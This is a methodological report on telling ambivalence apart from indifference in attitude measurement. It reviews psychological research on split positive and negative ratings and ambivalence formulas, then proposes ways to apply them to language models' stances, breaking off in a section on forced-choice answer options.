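# Telling ambivalence apart from indifference when measuring the stances of AI models

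## Why the middle of an attitude scale can mean two different things

On an attitude scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), a person may rate both a stapler and a household robot 4, but for opposite reasons. The stapler is mildly useful, and the person has almost nothing to say for or against it. The robot might do the chores and provide some company, but it might also carry a camera around the house that a stranger could break into, so the person has a good deal to say on both sides. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let’s not be indifferent about robots*, used this pair of objects to show how much a middle rating can hide.

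Psychologists call the attitude to the stapler indifference and the attitude to the robot ambivalence. They have known for decades that ordinary rating scales don't distinguish the two, and they have built measures to tell them apart. The same problem now arises when researchers use survey questions to find out which values are favoured in the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that answers "neutral" on a question about euthanasia may have strong tendencies in both directions or hardly any tendency at all.

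### Two quantities on one scale

A model's *stance* is its tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably, which researchers infer from its answers or internal workings. Let P be the strength of the favourable evaluation and N the strength of the unfavourable evaluation of the same thing, each from 0 to 10. Every stance, like every human attitude, is then a point on a plane with axes P and N. *Ambivalence* is the corner where both are high, and *indifference* is the opposite corner, where both are low or zero. A *univalent stance* is high on one axis and low on the other, which is what most people mean by having an opinion.

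| Illustrative case | P | N | P − N | P + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ambivalence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Univalent, favourable | 9 | 1 | +8 | 10 |
| Univalent, unfavourable | 1 | 9 | −8 | 10 |

A *bipolar scale*, which runs from "very negative" to "very positive", records a single number. On the simplest account, that number is P − N, the positive evaluation minus the negative. The subtraction discards the *intensity* of the evaluation, P + N, and it discards more of it in the middle of the scale than at the ends. If P and N each range from 0 to 10, a net score of +10 requires P = 10 and N = 0, so the intensity must be 10. A net score of +8 leaves the intensity somewhere between 8 and 12, and a net score of 0 is compatible with any intensity from 0 to 20. A researcher therefore learns least about intensity from a rating at the midpoint.

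*Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) gives the example of a pecan pie, which a person may like very much for its taste and dislike very much for its calories. Asked to rate the pie on a single scale from bad to good, that person picks the midpoint to try to do justice to both feelings. Schneider and Schwarz also separate ambivalence from uncertainty, since the person can be quite sure that the pie is both delicious and fattening. Midpoint answers can also come from ignorance or, in a language model, from training that teaches it to decline to take sides.

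### From a line to a plane

Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, trace the single line from negative to positive, with neutral in between, to Louis Thurstone's work in the late 1920s. They use Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, to show what the line leaves out. If Hamlet rated suicide as "neutral" or "slightly positive", his answer would omit most of what an audience learns about him from the soliloquy. Priester and Petty also list objections to the single line from the 1940s onwards, which they say came "at surprisingly regular intervals".

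Kaplan named the difficulty "the ambivalence-indifference problem" in a 1972 paper, and proposed a change to the semantic differential, a standard technique in which respondents place a thing on a scale between two opposed adjectives, such as good and bad. Kaplan split the scale at the middle so that respondents rated the favourable and unfavourable sides separately, and provided a formula to combine the two ratings into one ambivalence score.

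*Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space* (Cacioppo and Berntson, 1994) later offered a theory of why the instrument needed this repair. It reviewed evidence that favourable and unfavourable evaluation are partly separate processes. A stimulus that activates both only slightly produces neutrality, while one that activates both strongly produces maximal conflict. Cacioppo and Berntson accepted that one side often falls as the other rises, but they argued that psychologists should ask when the two move in opposition, when they move together and when only one moves.

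A single line from bad to good seems natural even if the two processes are separate. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, attribute this to behaviour. An animal cannot approach a thing and back away from it at the same time, so any earlier processing has to end in one net tendency. They compare this with spinal reflexes, in which the signal that bends a limb also inhibits the muscles that straighten it. The brain can still tense both sets of muscles at once, and the limb then looks as still as it would at rest.

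They also make an argument from evolution. Suppose each process can rise, fall or stay the same. Two processes that can move independently give an animal nine possible combinations. If they always moved in opposition, there would be only three, and a single process would work just as well. This makes separate processes plausible but does not prove that they exist, since evolution does not always remove what is redundant.

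Other psychologists disagreed. Cacioppo and colleagues report that most researchers at the time assumed a single evaluative channel. Peter Lang and colleagues accepted two motivational systems, one for appetite and one for defence, but held that activity in one always goes with inactivity in the other. On that view, strong P and strong N would never occur together, so the plane would reduce to a line and a bipolar scale would lose no information. Cacioppo and colleagues accept that the startle reflex seems to work this way, but deny that human evaluation as a whole does.

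If favourable and unfavourable attitudes were two ends of one line, people who scored high on one should score low on the other, giving a strongly negative correlation. Stapels and Eyssel cite a questionnaire on robots by Syrdal and colleagues that measured each attitude on a separate subscale and was completed by 1,000 Japanese and 146 European respondents. The two subscales correlated at +0.21 over the whole sample and at +0.01 among the Japanese respondents. Some people agree with whatever statement they read, which would push the correlation upwards, so the results are stronger evidence against a single line than evidence of how independent the two attitudes are.

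### Ratings that concealed ambivalence

Stapels and Eyssel tested this directly in two steps, starting with a pilot study to find something that people would rate the same as a robot. Thirty-nine participants at Cologne rated words and pictures from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The word "robot" averaged 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. Because failing to find a difference is weak evidence of sameness, Stapels and Eyssel also ran an equivalence test to check whether the difference was reliably smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. The test showed equivalence between "robot" and "stapler" but did not show equivalence between "robot" and "stone", so they dropped the stone.

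A group average at the midpoint could also arise because half the participants love robots and half hate them. The spread of the pilot ratings makes an extreme split unlikely. If the group had split evenly between 1 and 7, the standard deviation would have been about 3, but for "robot" it was 1.22.

In the main experiment, 45 participants, nearly all students at Bielefeld, rated both robots and staplers on 9-point scales. They gave one overall rating from negative to positive, one for the favourable aspects while ignoring the unfavourable ones, and one for the unfavourable aspects while ignoring the favourable ones. Stapels and Eyssel computed *potential ambivalence* from the last two ratings. Participants also rated how conflicted, indecisive and mixed they felt, which gives *felt ambivalence*. A last item measured arousal, from boring to exciting.

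| Measure (mean) | Robots | Staplers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, negative to positive | 5.89 | 5.80 | none detected |
| Potential ambivalence | 4.31 | 2.34 | 0.50 |
| Felt ambivalence | 5.70 | 2.99 | 1.41 |
| Arousal | 6.24 | 3.53 | 1.37 |

The overall ratings of the two objects again passed the equivalence test, but every other measure differed between them, by varying amounts. Stapels and Eyssel call all three effects large, but half a standard deviation is conventionally a medium effect, and individual scores for potential ambivalence varied widely. The difference in arousal could also arise simply because a robot is less familiar than a stapler and therefore more exciting.

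The main experiment measured ambivalence, but its overall ratings were mildly favourable, a little above 5, the midpoint of the 9-point scale. The pilot found ratings at the midpoint but didn't measure ambivalence. The experiment therefore doesn't quite demonstrate the claim for midpoint ratings, though the general claim still holds because intensity can't be recovered from P − N except at the extremes.

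A 2016 study by Iris Schneider and colleagues used 29 pictures from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection that psychologists use to evoke emotional responses. The collection lists these pictures as neutral, and participants rated them as neutral on bipolar scales. But Stapels and Eyssel recount that the same pictures varied widely on measures of ambivalence, and that participants reported more arousal when their response to a picture was more ambivalent. Schneider and Schwarz, who both worked on the study, conclude that many supposedly neutral stimuli are in fact ambivalent. This complicates any experiment that uses such pictures as its emotionally flat comparison.

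The distinction also matters in practice. Stapels and Eyssel suggest that a person who is indifferent to robots might welcome reasons to like them, whereas an ambivalent person already has such reasons and needs an answer to a particular worry, perhaps about privacy. They cite a 2017 European survey in which over 80,000 people gave their views of robots on bipolar scales, and the average was near the middle. A manufacturer could not tell from that average which approach to take.

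### How a language model produces an answer

All of that evidence concerns people. Applying the distinction to language models requires a rough idea of what there is to measure in them.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The finished text is a *sampled answer*, and asking the same question again may produce a different one. The *answer probabilities* are the probabilities used to draw the tokens. Only some companies let researchers see them.

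Asked for a rating from 1 to 7, one model might put 90% of its probability on "4", while another might put 45% on "2", 45% on "6" and the remaining 10% on "4". Both average 4 or very near it, so telling them apart requires the probabilities or a large number of sampled answers. The second model's split might reflect ambivalence, but it might also come from two readings of an unclear question or from having no settled tendency. A spread of answers is therefore at best a clue to ambivalence.

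Models acquire their basic abilities by learning to predict large amounts of text, in which people argue for and against nearly everything. Developers then train them further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, which turns them into assistants that follow instructions. This *post-training* also shapes how they respond to contested subjects, so a polite refusal to take sides may result from it and give little information about the model's underlying evaluations.

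Between the question and the probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers who have the model's files can record these and train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. Probes on the activations of twelve models predicted these choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a statistical model that Ren and colleagues had fitted to the choices themselves. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires altering the activations and observing what changes.

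Ren and colleagues also asked each model to rate how happy a conversation had made it from 1 to 7, with 4 labeled "neither happy nor unhappy". This scale is bipolar, so a 4 can mean either ambivalence or indifference, as with the ratings of a robot or a stapler.

Models give middling answers often enough for this to matter. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and the models chose the midpoint too often and the endpoints too rarely. In the follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did. People gave extreme answers 27% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 2.4% of the time. Because the models were playing assigned characters, these results show how they tend to answer but provide little evidence of their own stances.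 Such a tendency would still make any bipolar measure of stance harder to interpret.

When models answer for themselves, researchers have tended to pool the different kinds of middle answer. In an experiment reported in *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could choose between two alternatives or answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the question asked for a stated preference, those last two options made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. The paper interprets them as signs of "uncertainty or indifference", which leaves out the possibility of strong reasons on both sides. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) chose questions on which people are divided and counted "neutral", "debatable" and "both" as neutrality. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding out when a model takes a side, but it cannot show why a model took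 none.

For a baseline, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) constructs an artificial respondent that always gives the exact centre of the scale. The paper describes this respondent as one that "holds no substantive position", which is true by design. It also reports that two real models, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large model from Mistral, tend to favour middle answers, but concluding that they hold no substantive position would require evidence from outside the scale.

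### Stances without feelings

Human ambivalence is often unpleasant, and part of the evidence is that people say so. It is not safe to assume anything comparable about a language model, so this report uses "stance" in a functional sense, for a state defined by what causes it and what it changes in the model's behaviour. Williams similarly defines functional versions of pleasure and displeasure by their causal role, leaving open whether anything experiences them. The philosopher David Chalmers has a similar concept for belief, which he calls "quasi-belief". As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains it, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not the belief is genuine.

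Language models call for even more caution because developers train them to reproduce human conversation. A model that writes "I feel torn" may be repeating what people write in similar contexts. The counterpart of felt ambivalence in a model is therefore *reported ambivalence*, which is a fact about its answers. Williams also argues that current experiments do not adequately distinguish functional pleasure and displeasure from related things such as preferences, judgements of value and role-play. A stance requires less than pleasure does, so a stable judgement of value would be enough. Role-play remains a problem because an evaluation that belongs to an assigned character may disappear when the model stops playing that character.

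The difference between ambivalence and indifference does not depend on feeling. A bank's formula for scoring loan applicants, for example, might add 40 points for a high income and subtract 40 for a past default. An applicant with both scores zero, and so does one with an empty file. The formula has no feelings about either applicant. But if the bank discovers that the default was a clerical error, the first applicant's score rises to 40, while the second's stays at zero. Likewise, a model with strong evaluations on both sides of a question should respond to changes that would not affect an indifferent one.

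It is also hard to know where to look for those evaluations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional attitudes, which are typically inactive until something triggers them. A stance is a tendency, so it is dispositional, but a probe detects only what is active during a particular prompt. If a prompt mentions only the benefits of a robot, a strong unfavourable evaluation might stay inactive, and the stance would then appear univalent in the probe's results.

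Some models may also have no separate internal values for P and N. Williams notes that neuroscientists have not settled whether the human brain registers pleasantness and unpleasantness on one dimension or two. A model that computed only a net evaluation of a robot might still give strong answers to separate questions about the robot's good and bad sides, by assembling each answer from arguments in its training text when asked.

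## Rating the favourable and unfavourable sides separately

Since a single scale combines P and N, the obvious remedy is to ask for each separately, as Stapels and Eyssel did with robots and staplers. Psychologists have collected these *split ratings* from people for half a century and know a fair amount about their strengths and faults. Language models are a harder case because they can produce points for and against almost anything.

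### How people give split ratings

*Ambivalence about Social Welfare* (Gainous, 2008) used the method in a telephone poll of 607 registered voters in Florida. Interviewers read out seven things the government might do, such as helping homeless people find a place to live. Voters rated their positive feelings about each from 1 (none) to 4 (extremely positive), "while ignoring or setting aside for the moment any negative feelings". After some questions on other subjects, the interviewers went through the same seven again and asked only about negative feelings.

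Priester and Petty used a scale from 0 to 10. They told participants beforehand that a person might have many thoughts and feelings on both sides of a subject, or few on either, so that nobody would think two high ratings were a mistake. Half the participants rated the positive side first and half the negative. The subjects ranged from legalised abortion and higher tuition fees to the participant's mother and neutral-toned wall paint. About half an hour before or after these separate ratings, participants also rated their felt ambivalence on three scales, which Priester and Petty averaged.

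Some people probably misunderstand the instructions. On each of Gainous's seven questions, between 2% and 7% of voters gave the highest rating to both sides, which Gainous takes as a sign of how common ambivalence is. But the largest group, 44 voters, did so when asked about protecting the retirement benefits citizens have already built up, and it is hard to see what so many people would find extremely bad about that. Some may have meant that they would feel terrible if the benefits were lost, or may have given the highest rating to everything. Gainous concedes that the wording is complicated enough to confuse people.

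### Both ratings in one response

The *evaluative space grid*, published by Larsen and colleagues in 2009, collects both ratings at once. Respondents choose one cell in a five-by-five grid, with positivity from 0 to 4 along one axis and negativity from 0 to 4 along the other.

The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* has a diagram that labels the two diagonals of the space underlying the grid. Along the *reciprocity* diagonal, the favourable side rises as the unfavourable side falls, and a bipolar scale covers only this diagonal. Along the *coactivity* diagonal, both sides rise together, from indifference to ambivalence.

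In the experiments that introduced the grid, people's grid ratings of gamble outcomes agreed closely with their ratings on two separate scales. Because the grid takes only one response, participants could also report their reactions every tenth of a second, and they reported positive and negative reactions to some outcomes at the same moment. However, respondents see both axes at once, so they can't really ignore one side while rating the other.

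### From two ratings to one score

Researchers usually combine P and N into a single score for potential ambivalence, using one of several proposed methods. Let S be the stronger of the two ratings and W the weaker.

Kaplan's formula subtracts the gap between the two sides from the intensity: (P + N) − |P − N|. The result is always 2W, twice the weaker side's rating, so the stronger side doesn't affect the score. Irwin Katz and colleagues, who studied racial attitudes, multiplied the two ratings instead. Priester and Petty report that one of those colleagues, Glen Hass, later advised against using the product.

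William Scott considered two formulas in the 1960s. He took the first, W²/S, from a theory that frustration is greatest when two competing tendencies are both strong and equally matched. This formula gives every completely one-sided attitude a score of zero, however weak or strong. Scott thought this was a defect. His other formula, (2W + 1)/(S + W + 2), gives a strong one-sided attitude a lower score than a weak one.

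The most popular formula is Dale Griffin's, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 in *Let's not be indifferent about (attitudinal) ambivalence*. It is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, the average strength of the two sides minus the gap between them. It differs from Kaplan's only in giving intensity half the weight, so raising the stronger side's rating lowers the score.

Priester and Petty's *gradual threshold model* is the most elaborate. They add 1 to each rating to avoid trouble with zeros, then compute 5(W + 1)^p − (S + 1)^(1/(W + 1)), where p is below 1 and was estimated at between 0.4 and 0.5. The first term rises quickly with the first few points of W and more slowly after that. The second term lowers the score more when the dominant side is stronger, but its exponent shrinks as W grows, so the subtraction soon becomes negligible.

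The table applies each formula to four stances on a scale from 0 to 4, with p set to 0.4. The formulas use different units, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Measure | Formula | Ambivalent (4, 4) | Indifferent (0, 0) | Univalent (4, 0) | Moderate on both sides (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 2W | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Katz | S × W | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Scott, from frustration theory | W²/S | 4 | undefined | 0 | 2 |
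| Scott, revised | (2W + 1)/(S + W + 2) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Griffin | (3W − S)/2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Gradual threshold | 5(W + 1)^0.4 − (S + 1)^(1/(W + 1)) | 8.14 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 6.32 |
| Intensity | P + N | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every formula gives the ambivalent stance its highest score, but none gives its lowest score only to indifference. Kaplan's and Katz's formulas give indifferent and univalent stances the same score. Griffin's formula, Scott's revised formula and the gradual threshold model all score indifference higher than a univalent stance. Scott's earlier formula divides zero by zero when both ratings are zero. When Priester and Petty tested it, they therefore had to leave out the 121 of their 2,166 responses that showed no reaction on either side.

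Researchers should also check which version of a formula they have. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, prints Scott's revised formula with a 1 in the denominator where Priester and Petty have a 2. With the 1, the numerator equals the denominator whenever the two ratings are equal, so complete indifference and extreme ambivalence both score 1.

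A low ambivalence score therefore doesn't show indifference. A stance of (0, 0) has a Griffin score of 0, but so does (3, 1), a fairly definite opinion with one reservation. Reporting intensity as well distinguishes these two stances, because their intensities are 0 and 4. Intensity alone isn't enough, because (4, 0) and (2, 2) both have an intensity of 4. The simplest solution is to publish P and N, from which anybody can compute both measures.

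### Potential and felt ambivalence in people

If these scores measure something real, people with high potential ambivalence should also tend to say they feel conflicted. In Priester and Petty's first experiment, with 323 students, potential ambivalence predicted felt ambivalence only moderately. The correlations for the older formulas ran from 0.36 for Katz's to 0.44 for Griffin's, so even the best accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure of felt ambivalence, which averaged three ratings that agreed only moderately with one another (a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect). This limits how well any formula could predict that average.

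The scores from the different formulas were so highly correlated that the overall figures were of little use for choosing between them. Priester and Petty therefore looked at how felt ambivalence changed with S and W. It rose with W, but each extra point added less than the one before. A higher score for the stronger side went with less felt ambivalence when W was 0 or 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, but made no detectable difference when W was higher.

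Priester and Petty designed the gradual threshold model to fit this pattern, so they needed new data to test it. In two further experiments, 151 students read lists of traits, such as "loyal" and "greedy", that described 16 fictitious people, and then rated how mixed, conflicted and indecisive their impressions were. Priester and Petty varied the numbers of favourable and unfavourable traits separately, from none to five in one experiment and from none to seven in the other. The same pattern appeared, and because they controlled which traits each student saw, these experiments also show that mixed information causes people to feel ambivalent, which the first experiment could not establish. The new model's correlation with felt ambivalence was 0.52, hardly better than the 0.50 for Griffin's formula, so its advantage is that it reproduces the shape of the results.

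One part of that pattern makes felt ambivalence a poor test for indifference. Among people who had nothing to say against a thing, those with little to say for it reported more felt ambivalence than those with a lot to say for it. Priester and Petty suggest that people may partly be reporting uncertainty, or that people who know only one good thing about something suspect there is bad news they haven't heard. Either way, a person can report some conflict while seeing hardly anything good or bad in the thing.

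Riketta instead compared the formulas by how well they detected experimentally induced ambivalence. One hundred German students each read about a fictitious student with four traits, which were all favourable, all unfavourable or one of three mixtures. Scores on every formula differed between the groups, and the group difference explained between 12% (Scott's revised formula) and 21% (Kaplan's) of the variation in scores. Griffin's formula, Kaplan's, Katz's, Scott's earlier one and the gradual threshold model all failed to separate an even mixture of traits reliably from a three-to-one mixture, although the students' direct reports of ambivalence did separate them. Only 20 students read the even mixture, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. No group received bland information or no information at all, so the experiment tested whether the formulas separate ambivalence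 from a one-sided attitude, but not from indifference.

Gainous found almost no relationship between potential and felt ambivalence. Half the voters in the Florida poll heard a question about government spending that offered being "torn between the two" as an answer, and 24% of them chose it. The correlation between that choice and potential ambivalence was 0.06. When interviewers didn't offer the option, 13% volunteered a mixed answer, and the correlation was −0.08. However, the question about being torn asked voters to choose between more services and lower spending in general, while the split ratings covered seven specific policies. A voter may be torn about the size of government and still have no doubts about good schools.

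Gainous nevertheless prefers split ratings, because factors that should cause ambivalence, such as mixed feelings about the people who benefit from welfare, predicted them better. That comparison is somewhat biased towards split ratings, since Gainous also measured the mixed feelings with split ratings, using the same four-point scale and formula. Voters who gave high numbers to everything would have scored high on both measures.

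### The objection that the scores measure something simpler

Locke and Braun (2009) argue in *Ambivalence versus Valence* that ambivalence scores often only measure how much people dislike something, or how much they like it. For anyone whose attitude is mainly favourable, Griffin's formula becomes (3N − P)/2, so a one-point change in N moves the score three times as far as a one-point change in P. The score therefore mostly measures N in a group where nearly everybody is favourable, and P in a group where nearly everybody is unfavourable.

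Locke and Braun show how ambivalence scores can mislead, using ratings of six activities by 286 American students. Students with mainly favourable attitudes to exercise outnumbered those with mainly unfavourable ones by 51 to 1. For cheating on exams, the ratio was 1 to 29. Students with higher ambivalence scores exercised less and cheated more. Locke and Braun's explanation is that students who saw more bad in exercise did less of it, and students who saw more good in cheating did more of it. A researcher looking only at the ambivalence scores might conclude instead that ambivalence weakens good habits and encourages bad ones. But among the few students with a mainly unfavourable view of exercise, higher ambivalence scores went with *more* exercise, as Locke and Braun's explanation predicts.

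Locke and Braun recommend a regression on the ratings themselves. Let Y be the outcome to be predicted, such as how often somebody exercises, and let B be 1 if P is larger than N, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if they are equal. The full equation is

Y = b₀ + b₁P + b₂N + b₃B + b₄BP + b₅BN.

The terms P and N allow each side to have its own effect. The last two terms test the idea specific to ambivalence, that a side's effect depends on whether it is the stronger or the weaker one. A researcher who uses Griffin's formula assumes that b₁ and b₂ are equal, that b₃ is zero, that b₄ is −2b₁ and that b₅ is 2b₁, whereas the regression estimates all five coefficients from the data.

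The terms specific to ambivalence did not detectably improve the prediction of behaviour beyond the separate effects of P and N. They did improve the prediction of conflicted feelings, at least marginally, for five of the six activities. Locke and Braun studied life satisfaction in American and Chinese students, using positive and negative statements about the self, and again found that the ambivalence terms added nothing detectable to P and N.

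A different formula wouldn't solve the problem, because the common ones gave nearly identical results in this data. The objection applies to treating the combined score as a cause of something else. The regression still needs split ratings, and they can still distinguish (4, 4) from (0, 0). If researchers found that a language model declined to answer more often on topics where its ambivalence score was high, they would have to check that a high N alone didn't explain it. That check would require ratings on many topics, because a regression can't be run on a single stance.

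### The objection that one line is enough

Joshua McGrane offers a different defence of the single line from negative to positive. McGrane argues that this bipolar measurement is compatible with ambivalence if researchers change the *scaling model*, the assumption that connects a person's position on the line to their answers.

Under the usual assumption, the further people are towards the favourable end, the more they agree with every favourable statement. In an *unfolding model*, people agree with statements close to their own position and reject those that are far away in either direction. Somebody in the middle might agree that robots are sometimes useful and that they are sometimes a nuisance, but reject the claims that robots are wonderful and that they are a menace. Separate ratings of the two mild statements would look like ambivalence, although this person has one moderate position.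 If many people in a sample are like this, agreement with favourable statements need not correlate negatively with agreement with unfavourable ones, even if attitudes vary along only one dimension. Correlations near zero, like the ones in the robot questionnaire, are therefore weaker evidence for two dimensions than they seem.

This is a good reason to be careful with mild statements. But an unfolding model predicts that nobody will strongly accept the extreme statements on both sides, and a person who finds the same thing both wonderful and terrible is a clear case of ambivalence. The model also has trouble telling this person from someone who is indifferent to a stapler. Both would be in the middle of the line, so something else has to explain why one agrees with many statements and the other with hardly any. A researcher could add a second number for how wide a range of statements each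 person accepts, but it would serve much the same purpose as intensity.

McGrane's argument suggests checking both people and models with statements on each side that range from mild to extreme. A respondent who accepts the mild statements and rejects the extreme ones may be moderate rather than ambivalent. Ambivalence requires agreeing with strong statements on both sides.

### Putting the questions to a model

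Allen and colleagues (2025) asked a language model, in separate questions, whether it could verify a factual claim and whether it could refute it. A claim that the model can only verify counts as true, and one that it can only refute counts as false. If it can do neither, it lacks the knowledge, and if it seems able to do both, its knowledge is inconsistent. A single question about whether the claim is true would tend to fail to distinguish these last two cases, much as a bipolar scale fails to distinguish indifference from ambivalence. The parallel is limited because a model that both verifies and refutes the same claim has made a mistake, whereas a model can have strong evaluations on both sides of euthanasia without making one.

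Machine-learning systems that measure people have also used the ambivalence formulas. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to detect ambivalence and hesitancy in videos of people answering questions. The system estimates P and N from the emotional tone of the speaker's words, then feeds them to a classifier along with Griffin's score and the smaller of the two values. Its results improved after two changes: adding these and several dozen other features about speech and wording, and averaging five copies of the system. The experiment doesn't show how much the ambivalence scores contributed.

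Split ratings could also be used to measure a model's own stance. The procedure proposed below has no experimental results to support it, and it needs several changes from the version for people.

If a researcher asks for P and N in the same conversation, the model computes the second answer from text that includes the first. A "4" for the favourable side might make a "4" for the unfavourable side more likely through repetition, or less likely because self-contradictory text is rarer. Starting a new conversation for each rating removes this problem. Priester and Petty, who studied people, could only separate their questionnaires by half an hour and hope that participants weren't trying to be consistent.

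Small changes in a question can shift a model's answer, so researchers should not rely on a single wording. They might write ten versions of each question, for example by replacing "favourable" with "positive" or "good", and present each version with the scale running from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 0. That gives 20 prompts for P and 20 for N. The average of each set of answers is the estimate, and the spread indicates how reliable it is. If P is 1 under some wordings and 4 under others, the model may have no stable evaluation to measure.

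One sampled answer is a poor estimate of a model's rating. A researcher with access to the answer probabilities can instead calculate the expected rating by multiplying each possible rating by its probability, adding up the results, and dividing by the total probability of the numerical answers. Suppose the probabilities of the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The weighted sum is 1.44 and the probabilities add up to 0.50, so the expected rating is 1.44/0.50, or 2.88. The other 0.50 is the probability of words that begin a refusal. The researcher should report it alongside the expected rating and not count refusals as zeros, which would treat them as evidence of indifference.

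A scale from 0 to 4 is convenient because each rating is usually a single token. On a scale up to 10, the probability of "1" may include answers that would have continued as "10". Without access to probabilities, the researcher has to sample many answers and average them. This is also necessary for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since the probabilities of the ratings depend on the particular reasoning.

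The three scales for conflicted, indecisive and mixed reactions can be used with models with little change, and they measure how much ambivalence a model reports. Researchers should keep this score separate from P and N, because it is only moderately related to them even in people.

The evaluative space grid can be adapted too, and it can show which ratings occur together, which separate ratings can't. Suppose a model gives an expected rating of 2 for each side. It might nearly always answer (2, 2), or it might answer (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so that every answer is one-sided but the side changes. If the researcher averages the ratings first, Griffin's formula gives a score of 2 in both cases. If the researcher scores each answer first and then averages the scores, the model that changes sides gets −2, the score of a univalent stance.

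Separate conversations can't distinguish these cases because they don't show which P goes with which N. Each answer on the grid contains both. The researcher can give each of the 25 cells a letter, ask for one letter, and read the probability of every cell. The letters should be shuffled between prompts in case the model is more likely to choose some of them regardless of what they stand for. As with people, the drawback of the grid is that the model doesn't set one side aside while rating the other, so a careful study would use both methods and compare the results.

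### A stance or a summary of the debate

Even if all of this works perfectly, P and N may reflect the public debate and little of the model's own stance. A model asked for the bad side of a stapler can mention jams, pierced fingers and paper that is harder to recycle, and it might give N a rating of 2 because of this list. It can do the same for vaccines, marriage or neutral-toned wall paint.

Researchers studying people encountered a version of this problem before language models existed. Some political scientists measured ambivalence by counting the opposing points that respondents raised in interviews. Gainous objects that a respondent who raises points on both sides may simply have "sufficient information to cite both sides evenly" and still clearly favour one side, or neither. This applies mainly to well-informed people, but it is the normal case for language models because they are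 well informed about almost every public controversy. The method Martins and colleagues used on videos would have the same problem if someone applied it to a model's essays, since an even-handed essay contains positive and negative words whether or not the model leans either way.

One way to look for the difference is to ask the same question in several forms. The table shows only the questions for P, using a carbon tax as the example. The questions for N would reverse the two sides.

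| What the question asks for | Wording |
|---|---|
| The model's own evaluation | Setting aside anything bad about a carbon tax, how favourable is your own evaluation of it, from 0 to 4? |
| What people think | Setting aside anything people dislike about a carbon tax, how favourable are people's evaluations of it, from 0 to 4? |
| The state of the argument | How strong are the best arguments in favour of a carbon tax, from 0 to 4? |

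Suppose a model gives a carbon tax (3.1, 0.9) when asked for its own evaluation and (2.8, 2.9) when asked what people think. Its first answer is then more than a description of public opinion. Now suppose that on euthanasia it gives (2.9, 2.8) and (3.0, 3.1). These answers nearly match, and a single topic isn't enough to tell why. The word "own" may have made no difference, so that the model described the debate both times, or the model may itself be ambivalent, with strong evaluations on both sides that happen to resemble the public's.

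A large set of topics can help show whether high ratings on both sides reflect a model's own ambivalence or only the arguments people make, especially if it includes topics for which these two explanations predict different ratings. People disagree about astrology, for example, but a model may consistently advise against relying on it. If that model gives astrology high ratings on both sides and calls them its own evaluation, they conflict with its advice and probably describe the debate. Few people care much about wall paint, but a model can list many advantages and drawbacks, so high ratings on both sides would suggest that it is counting arguments.

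Researchers could also use a regression across all the topics to predict the model's own ratings from its ratings of public opinion and of the arguments. The part that the regression fails to predict might reflect the model's own stance. If that part is no larger than the variation between different wordings of the same question, the separate favourable and unfavourable ratings give no evidence that the model has a stance distinct from the public debate.

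A clear difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about people would be encouraging but not proof, because post-training could produce it by teaching the model how an assistant should describe its own views. Split ratings depend on self-description however the questions are worded, so any claim that a model is ambivalent also needs evidence from what it does when it has to choose.

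## Answer options that separate being torn from not caring

Split ratings describe a stance towards one thing. Researchers who want to know what a model does when it has to choose usually give it two options and ask which is better. Developers also collect much of the human feedback they use in post-training by asking people to pick the better of two answers.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a runaway trolley to illustrate what a forced choice can hide. In one case the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In another it will hit either the respondent's mother or a thousand strangers. A respondent who has to answer will name one option each time, and the two answers look equally firm in the data. Yet the first case is one of indifference, since hardly anybody cares which object is hit. The second is, for many people,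 a case of *conflict*, meaning that they have strong reasons for each option but those reasons do not settle the choice.

A single "neutral" option means respondents don't have to invent a preference, but they may choose it both when they are torn and when they don't care. The researcher then can't tell the two apart, as with the midpoint of a rating scale.

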